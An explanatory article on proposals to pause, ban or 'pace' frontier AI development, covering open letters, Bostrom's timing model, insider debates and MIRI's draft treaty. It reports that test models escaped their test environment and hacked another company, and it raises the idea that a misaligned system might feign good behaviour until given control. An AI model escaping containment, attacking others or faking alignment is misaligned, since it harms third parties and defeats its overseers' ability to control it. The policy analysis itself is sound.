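# Pausing or banning frontier AI, and what safety-minded staff inside the labs can do about it

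## What a pause, a ban and "pacing" mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, politicians and, more recently, the labs' own executives have proposed stopping or slowing this work because they fear the systems will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. News reports often use "pause", "ban", "slowdown" and "pacing" interchangeably, but many supporters of one reject another.

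A pause is a halt to some defined part of frontier development, meant to end after a set time or when stated conditions are met. A ban is a legal prohibition on building a class of AI system that lasts until lawmakers repeal it or the conditions for lifting it are met. For example, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of development, which may include slowing it without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026).

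Pauses also differ in how they depend on other parties. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops without an agreement that others will too. A conditional pause starts or continues only if stated conditions hold. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty under which states would pause once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. In a coordinated pause, several companies or countries agree to stop and can check compliance. A plan can move from one form to another. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as the competition allowed, only if the talks failed.

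### Five features of a proposal

Five details turn a slogan into a proposal: what stops, whom it binds, what starts it, how others check it and what ends it.

A pause or ban could apply to training, research or release, and a rule against one would still allow the others. A training run is the long computation on many specialised chips that produces a model. Pretraining is its most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a large dataset. Capability research is the search for methods that make models better, much of it in small experiments, and automated AI research is the part of that search that AI systems carry out themselves. Release means offering a finished model to customers. A lab barred only from releasing a model could still use it internally to help build the next one.

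Anthropic's delay of late 2026 illustrates the five features. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, while smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay applied only to Anthropic. The company chose it, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. The delay is weakest on checking. TechTrenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work on security and on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) is good enough to proceed. The post accepted that there had probably been some delay, since Anthropic had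 told investors of one in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

By the definitions above, this is a unilateral pause of one stage of development. Yet Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He was rejecting a halt to all AI development while halting one stage of it, so any argument about whether someone is "for a pause" has to start by specifying what would stop.

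### Four proposals compared

The public debate took shape with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. In 2024 the campaign group PauseAI set out a plan for a global pause by treaty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is much shorter than its 2023 letter. In July 2026 employees of the labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a request to the US government.

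| | Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | PauseAI, 2024 version | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, unless proven safe | Nothing yet |
| Whom it binds | All AI labs | Not specified | All UN member states and the developers in them | Nobody |
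| What starts it | The labs' own decision, at once; failing that, governments | A prohibition, by means not specified | A treaty, though single countries may go first | No trigger set |
| How others check it | "Public and verifiable", method left open | Not specified | Chip tracking, inspections, energy monitoring, whistleblowers | Signers want such tools built |
| What ends it | Time: at least six months | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support | Proof of safety and democratic control; possibly never | Does not arise |

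The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause was meant for a very small group of developers and would not stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. Some people had complained that nobody could say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The FAQ answers that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This is the idea of a compute cap, which limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model.

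During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The institute conceded that the wider reforms it wanted, such as new regulators and liability rules, would take longer, and hoped a pause would build the political will for them. It cited the precedent of genetic engineering in the 1970s, when scientists halted some recombinant DNA experiments and then drew up rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

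The pause did not happen. When the letter was released, Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The labs went on to train stronger models, and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures and wide press coverage. The institute reported that, in the week of the release, an advocacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases and UNESCO urged governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI. Amodei has since argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable. He ran one of the companies the letter addressed, so his view of 2023 is hardly neutral, but his question of what anyone would do with the extra time is a fair test of any pause.

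By 2025 the Future of Life Institute had dropped the fixed term and changed the target to superintelligence. Its new statement describes systems that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The accompanying press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most" instead, a lower bar that would cover systems sooner. Because superintelligence does not yet exist, the prohibition would stop nothing on its first day unless somebody decided which current training runs lead towards it. The statement does not name a body to make that decision or to declare that a scientific consensus exists.

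This vagueness helped the statement spread. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed a British prince, the political strategist Steve Bannon and a pioneer of neural networks among the statement's first backers, and the institute's website has since shown 134,015 signatures. The signers disagreed about what it meant. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quoted, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Under the definitions used here it is a ban, because it asks for a prohibition with conditions for lifting it. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, recorded the main objection, which was that the statement gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others made this complaint, and the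 blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a public consensus is what motivates people to work out the details.

PauseAI's plan defines a system as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over 10^12 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), if its training took over 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve releases, as well as new training runs above a much smaller size (PauseAI suggests a billion parameters). The group accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it says the world should never train such systems, and the pause would effectively become a ban. It wants individual countries to pause immediately but does not expect any of them to keep it up for long alone. In a 2026 appeal for funds, PauseAI described the pause as a way to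 prevent catastrophe, chosen partly because it is simple enough to organise a movement around.

### Why "pacing" won signatures that "pause" did not

In July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

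The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* attributes the letter's support to its wording. The letter distinguishes laying the groundwork for a future intervention from intervening now. It uses "pace", which lacks the history of "pause" or "shutdown", and does not spell out the full scale of the dangers its drafters had in mind. People could therefore sign without believing that it was time to act or holding any particular view of extinction risk. The letter also presents competition as the cause of the speed of development and calls for tools that would apply to all frontier labs, so signatories did not have to ask their own employer to fall behind.

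The signers hold different views on slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ball, who had criticized the 2025 statement for lacking details, had joined OpenAI by then and also signed. He said he did not know whether a deliberate slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

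Asking for the means to slow AI development is different from asking for a slowdown now. Those means would consist of agreed measurements, inspectors, legal powers and channels between governments. A person can want all of these and still think that development should continue at full speed today. Supporting a slowdown now also requires judging that the present danger outweighs the harm from delay, and the signers disagreed about that. The distinction was easy to miss, and CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), presented the letter as a plea to slow down. The report appeared just after OpenAI disclosed that two test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

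By September, Amodei was writing that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models, and he called that "pacing" too. The word can now mean either being able to slow development or actually slowing it. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute that month, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing but said the urgency required practical solutions.

### Recursive self-improvement and the problem of timing

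The staff request concerns "automated AI development" because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so progress may speed itself up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says "We are not there yet". In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true if Amodei meant a partial form, in which people still choose the goals.

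Most of the evidence for the partial loop comes from Anthropic itself. The company reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. In one research trial, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and were scored on how much of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

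Judgement about what to try next is the harder part to automate. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because of how the moments were chosen, the results show that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers in general.

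A fixed period of calendar time covers more and more AI progress, which makes policy harder. Anthropic estimates that the length of task models can reliably complete doubles about every four months, down from every seven months. Six months of development therefore multiplies task length by about 2.8, compared with 1.8 at the older rate. Negotiators and inspectors do not speed up in the same way. If governments wait for proof that the loop has closed before they start building tools to slow it, they may have very little time left to use them. This is also why some recent proposals target the loop itself. *'Beyond our control'* in The Business Times reported that Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use their latest models to train successors. Anthropic could be wrong about the trend. It says progress may level off or run into shortages of chips and energy,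 though it thinks this is unlikely.

### Insiders and what they control

In this debate, an insider is a current employee of a frontier lab, usually one worried about catastrophic risk. Safety researchers test models for dangerous behaviour and develop ways to align and monitor them. They control much of the evidence about whether a model is safe, and they can refuse to vouch for the model. Capability researchers and engineers build the next model, and they have power because the lab cannot easily replace their work. Executives decide when a training run starts, how much computing power it gets and whether the product ships. Staff can move between these groups. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security as part of its delay, with more than 100 others to follow.

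Automation would change what each group can do. Capability staff can slow a lab by withholding their labour only while the lab needs it, and Anthropic says the human role is narrowing at each step of development. It expects people to move from writing code to reviewing it, at which point human review may become the bottleneck. The company argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, each remaining researcher will direct far more work than before. Influence could then shift from the many who write code and run experiments to the few who set directions and approve results. For an employee deciding whether to use that influence now or save it for a later crisis, the speed of automation matters as much as it does for a government.

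## The case for and against pausing frontier AI

The argument for a pause rests on four premises: that frontier systems are gaining capabilities faster than people are learning to understand and control them, that a loss of control could cause irreversible harm, that researchers would use the extra time to make that harm less likely, and that governments or companies could maintain a pause long enough to matter. Anyone who rejects one of these premises has a reason to oppose a pause, and opponents often disagree about which one is false.

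### Is capability outrunning control?

Some people building these systems now assert the first premise. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the labs.

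Anthropic's attempt to measure whether its models could help novices make chemical or biological weapons supports the premise that understanding lags behind capability. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that this risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, describes this episode in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He calls the gap between the two findings a "grey zone" and expects labs to stay in it for a long time. A lab asking governments for a pause may therefore have no compelling evidence of danger to show them.

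Sceptics doubt that AI capability will keep growing in the way the case for a pause requires. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only as fast as observation and experiment allow. Alexander replied in an open letter that models which improve at one task tend to improve at the rest. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also noted that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that each time later models overcame the failures under discussion. This record favours Alexander's view that models will keep improving, but it doesn't settle whether a more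 capable model would be dangerous.

Other sceptics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but think catastrophe is unlikely. In an online debate among lab staff and their critics in 2025, one OpenAI employee said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades was tiny. The employee argued that killing everyone is very hard, few would want to do it, and many would work to stop it as the threat became visible. Karnofsky questioned the last point in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He suggested that a misaligned system's best strategy might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything, in which case they would never get the visible warning the employee was counting on.

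### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the second premise in its most extreme form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue for a global ban because they think human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Karnofsky is less certain. In 2023 he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if development stayed on roughly its current course, and in the 2025 interview he gave about even odds that things would go well even if humanity remained reckless. These numbers are judgements with no track record to test them against. The case for caution doesn't need precise estimates, though, because extinction is irreversible and even a 10% chance of it is very large.

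The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that waiting is irreversible too. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. His model takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist and not those of future generations. It also leaves out more exotic matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

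The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%.

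The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the tolerable risk would fall to 33%. The figure also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. Discounting future years at 3% annually, a rate Bostrom uses later in the paper, lowers the tolerable risk to about 44%.

The next version allows for waiting. Each year of delay, people die at rate m₀ (2.5% a year), and after a successful launch they would die at the much lower rate m₁ (about 0.07%). Meanwhile safety research shrinks the risk of catastrophe, which starts at p₀, at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is then

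t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if that comes out below zero. The formula balances the risk that another year of research would remove against the deaths during that year. Rearranging it gives the level of risk at which waiting stops paying. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is about 19%. A planner following the model would therefore launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because by then further delay would cost more expected years of life than it saved.

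The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each cell shows the best delay first with no discounting, then with a 3% discount rate.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None; none | None; never launch | None; never launch |
| 1% | None; none | None; 29.1 years | 14.3 years; 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months; 2.6 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 13.8 years; 15.8 years |
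| 50% | 2.6 years; 2.6 years | 3.9 years; 3.9 years | 4.6 years; 4.6 years |

Bostrom's model can support a delay, although readers have often taken the paper as a case against pausing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, for example, wrote in *Full speed ahead* that the paper makes a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. If someone puts the risk at 50% and expects safety research to cut it by a tenth each year, the best choice in the model is to wait about a decade. The results are also unstable if research makes no progress. At 50% risk, raising the discount rate from zero to 3% changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching. It changes back if life after superintelligence would be twice as good. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

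Leaving out future generations affects the result more than any of these settings. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated reducing existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) as the main moral priority from an impersonal point of view, which counts people who might live later. He acknowledges that on such a view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and was surprised to find that accepting a risk of even a few percent could be rational. The two thresholds, a few percent and 97%, differ mostly because they count different people's futures. A parent who would accept surgery with poor odds for themselves might refuse to impose the same odds on their grandchildren. Bostrom says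 that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The harm from delay also depends on what is paused. If only frontier training stopped, existing models would stay in use, and doctors and scientists could keep finding applications for them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, almost everyone who signed the July staff letter wants these benefits but does not want superintelligence in 2027. Growth might be very fast even under an ambitious slowdown. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed developing superintelligence gradually rather than in the next few years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with him, describe a plan under which economic growth would roughly double each year and just 8% of Americans would still hold paid jobs by the mid-2030s. These forecasts are uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, the choice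 is between fast and extremely fast change, and much of the medical progress that Bostrom wants would arrive during the slowdown.

### Would researchers use the time well?

Delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger. Many safety researchers doubt that an early pause would do much, because they can't study the dangers of systems that don't exist yet. Karnofsky notes that some key risks may appear only once systems are highly advanced. For this reason, Bostrom's model separates the time before the first system capable of AGI (artificial general intelligence, broadly a match for people across most work) from the time after it. Once that system exists, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall", and he assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for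 about another year, and diminishing returns after that.

On those assumptions the best plan is often to hurry at first and pause late. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but the world launches it after only 1.3 years because a year spent with the finished system improves safety more than a year spent preparing for it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), as saying that a pause might make sense at the very end, though it would be risky.

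There is little evidence for the assumed windfall in safety research. Anthropic's trial of Claude agents suggests that stronger models can speed up some of this research, but its result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A late pause would also come at the worst time to arrange one, because the finished system would be at its most valuable to the lab that held it and to anyone who wanted to steal it. Bostrom himself says that any lead the front-runner has now is a matter of months. Anyone who wants a late pause therefore has to prepare for it well in advance.

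Some of the necessary work doesn't need a more advanced model. Karnofsky cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that no one can currently protect a model's weights (its parameters after training) against the most capable state attackers. Doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to reach that level of security within about two years unless it paused development, possibly for years, or slowed it by a comparable amount. He concluded that Anthropic should not slow down alone, but his account is also good evidence that extra time would be useful if every developer had it.

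A similar answer applies to alignment research. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argued that researchers have put relatively little effort, almost none, into theoretical alignment, so nobody knows how far it could get without stronger models. If it stalled, developers could lift the pause and increase capability slowly. This reply counters the claim that a pause would achieve nothing, but it leaves open whether anyone would fund the theoretical work during the pause. A pause without a research plan would be a poor test of how far that work could get.

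### What happens when the pause ends

Critics also worry about an "overhang", a stock of chips and ideas that builds up during a pause and causes a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose a law stops large training runs for three years but leaves chip factories and small experiments alone. If the computing power available to a lab doubles each year, its first run after the pause could be eight times as large as its last one before it, and would also use three years of better algorithms. Society would have had no practice with the models in between. Bostrom thinks this could be more dangerous than steady progress. He warns that, in the extreme case, a pause might last until people could build dangerous systems on consumer hardware, when nobody could enforce it.

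Supporters of a pause can respond by proposing a wider one. In 2023 Karnofsky described an ideal global pause that would have stopped general capability improvements, production of the most useful chips, and research into better algorithms. In the 2025 debate, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be better than the present course, but much less hopeful about one that left out hardware and algorithms. A pause this wide would cost far more, because stopping advanced chip production would badly damage companies such as Nvidia, destroy jobs and lower share prices. A public that supports halting a few training runs might not support that.

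Lifting the pause in stages would also help. A regulator could raise a compute cap a little at a time and test each new generation of models before allowing the next. This works only if the regulator keeps its powers after the halt. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a narrow pause that ends on a fixed date, especially one short enough that investors keep buying chips while they wait. It is much weaker against a pause that covers chips and research and ends gradually.

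### Can a pause hold without doing other harm?

Politicians most readily object that if American labs stopped and Chinese labs did not, the frontier would pass to developers whom Washington trusts less. The same worry applies between companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that slowing down alone could leave less responsible developers in the lead. Critics think this argument ignores how others might react, as *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argued in June 2026.

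Supporters of a coordinated pause accept that slowing down unilaterally is risky, so they propose an agreement that binds both sides. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a report that urged the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Such a deal addresses that risk if each side can detect cheating. Without checks, Bostrom expects a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Secret programmes could then continue, and accusations of cheating could themselves cause a conflict.

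Enforcement has its own dangers. Bostrom worries that a state strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could slide towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security would push the work into the military, where fewer outsiders could see it. These problems grow with time, because general scientific progress makes AGI easier to build and governments would need ever tighter restrictions to prevent it. For this reason, *Deconfusing pauses* describes a permanent moratorium as an existential catastrophe in itself, but argues that one that ends after years or decades could be very valuable.

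Lifting a pause may be harder than it sounds. Bostrom describes a trap in which the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, so on each planned launch date they decide "not today". Supporters of a pause reply that governments would lift it once there was a global consensus to do so. That may be true, but requiring consensus means the pause could last as long as any large power objected.

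Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison. Controls on their spread did not keep North Korea from building them, but probably delayed it by decades without a world police state. AI is harder to control in some ways, since it is worth far more commercially and research can be cheap. The precedent suggests that governments could delay frontier AI for a long time with tolerable downsides, but shouldn't count on stopping it permanently. Going ahead without a pause risks concentrating power too. Axios lists the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies among the problems that a slower timetable could reduce.

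Bostrom weighs these trade-offs for different kinds of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead to work on safety, because that needs no enforcement and ends automatically when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but brings more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and permanence. An international prohibition with good verification could avoid the military loophole, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere. He also sees room for a smaller pause, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a limited period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

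The remaining objection is that if a pause is politically out of reach, campaigning for one may waste effort that could have won weaker rules. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign could discredit its supporters, or produce "safety theater" that burdens useful applications without addressing the real dangers.

The history of responsible scaling policies is some evidence against the claim that demanding a pause displaces a better route to one. These policies are a lab's own rules for which safeguards it must have before it builds or releases a more capable model. In 2023 Karnofsky promoted them as a compromise that people who disagreed about AI risk could all support, and hoped they would build a consensus for pausing under stated conditions. Supporters of a moratorium complained that the compromise made their own position look extreme. By 2026 Karnofsky reported real gains, including stronger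 defences against users who try to trick models into giving dangerous help, and said that having such a policy had become a substantial part of the most promising regulation. But governments had come nowhere near requiring a pause under any conditions, though many supporters of the policies had wanted a conditional one. Anthropic's new version of its policy also dropped the commitment not to proceed where that would be dangerous, a change that Zvi Mowshowitz criticised as a matter of trust in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

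### "It would be bad" and "it will not happen"

People who decline to campaign for a pause can still disagree about whether one would be good. The OpenAI employee in the 2025 debate opposed a ban on AGI in principle, saying it would deprive people of benefits, break promises and build up an overhang, but would happily have banned dangerous superintelligence in advance. Karnofsky, by contrast, has consistently said he would like the world to go slower.

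In 2023 he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, until people knew how to proceed with negligible risk of catastrophe. His doubts were about partial pauses, many of which he has opposed. He guessed, with little confidence, that a US law with broad public support would probably do good even before other countries joined. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and nobody was slowing down work on chips and algorithms.

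Since then Karnofsky has become more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In the 2025 interview he said that too many AI companies either do not believe in the risks or are willing to take them, so he rejected the idea that they are stuck in a race they would all like to leave. If everybody who shared his worries left the industry, he said, progress would slow only slightly. He still thought slower progress would be ideal. In 2026 he wrote that Anthropic should not commit in advance to pausing alone, but that he would not want it to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He could also imagine a unilateral pause to sound the alarm being the best option in the future. He has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company through her, so readers have reason to scrutinize his case for staying in the race.

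Anthropic now takes a similar position as a company. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the company called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier development. Meanwhile, Anthropic continued to develop frontier models.

What insiders owe the public depends on which of these views they hold. Someone who thinks a pause would do harm should say so if asked, and would be dishonest to endorse one. Someone who favours only a verified global pause can say that and name the conditions, which also keeps them from being counted as a supporter of any bill described as a pause. The case is harder for an employee who thinks a ban would be good but does not expect one. Doubts about the politics do not justify hiding that preference, but they may be a reason to spend one's time on something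 else.

### Should lab researchers endorse a ban they think unlikely?

The 2025 debate began with a proposal that safety researchers at the labs publicly support a ban on superintelligence. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined. He thought a ban might be good in theory but saw no realistic chance of one, and doubted that governments would carry it out well. He argued that if he spoke out, either nobody would notice or colleagues would resent it and he would lose influence over how the lab handled safety. He expected at most a few dozen of the labs' thousands of employees to join him, too few to add much when Nobel laureates had already given the same warning.

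One advocate, who co-wrote a book calling for a ban, disagreed, and his reasons did not depend on a ban being likely. He argued that policymakers look to the labs to judge whether the danger is real. When researchers describe the risks in public but never add that they would prefer everyone to stop, officials conclude that the researchers don't really believe what they say. He said he had heard this reaction from several elected officials. Insiders who keep quiet because a ban seems impossible therefore make one harder to achieve. He thought that even a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

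The endorsement the book's author wanted could be as small as a researcher mentioning in passing on a podcast that they wished the world would stop, then going back to talking about their work. The DeepMind researcher replied that large companies often bar staff who cause embarrassing headlines from speaking to the media, and he considered this normal. He favoured making the case inside the lab, perhaps with a widely shared memo. The book's author agreed that changing a lab's internal culture could be even more valuable for a researcher without a public profile. But he thought that a lab which punished such a mild remark was using its safety researchers to make the race look respectable, and that those researchers should consider leaving and saying why.

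The Anthropic employee who favoured a long moratorium said that expressing such views internally had done them little harm, though they would not expect the same everywhere. Another commenter opposed a pause but supported a colleague's decision to speak openly about one, and thought staff at OpenAI and other labs should feel free to discuss such questions.

The July 2026 staff letter drew more than a thousand signatures, which casts some doubt on the prediction that few would speak out. But the signers did not call for a ban, so the count does not show how many would have signed a call for one.

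The two sides in the debate were partly arguing about different acts. Campaigning for a ban takes time and may reduce an employee's influence, so the chance of success matters a great deal. If a journalist or legislator asks what the employee would prefer, a truthful answer takes a minute and is useful even if no ban follows, because the listener learns how serious the people closest to the work think the danger is. An employee can say that they would welcome a verified global halt, do not expect one, and are working on safety in the meantime. The DeepMind researcher's reasons count heavily against campaigning but much less against answering honestly, unless his employer would punish him for it.

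## How an international pause or ban would be defined and checked

A coordinated pause needs a written agreement on what countries must not do and a way for each country to catch the others cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted such an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the treaty article by article, with commentary and precedents from arms control. They treat their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise. They acknowledge that the political will to sign the treaty does not yet exist, and suggest working towards it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

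### The MIRI draft from start to finish

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first two members, and would act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

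The authors begin with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would threaten sanctions if those offers failed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

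The treaty's central promise is not to build artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test whether an AI could do this, so under the draft, anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The limits apply to things inspectors can measure, mainly computation and chips.

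A country would have to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would also have to ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, so that labs could not keep improving the frontier models they already had. Any other run above 10^22 FLOP would need permission. The developer would submit all its code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

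The draft would also ban anyone from keeping a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few private individuals own that many, so the rule would mostly affect companies, universities and governments. Intelligence services and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory.

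The restriction on research is the most contentious part. Countries would have to stop work on better training algorithms for general AI, and on anything that would make the treaty harder to check. The authors say they dislike restricting research and want to keep the ban narrow. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough to monitor through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes.

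Enforcement of the treaty would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project, wording broad enough to cover sabotage or a military strike. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. These measures would carry some of the risk of conflict that Bostrom associates with accusations of cheating.

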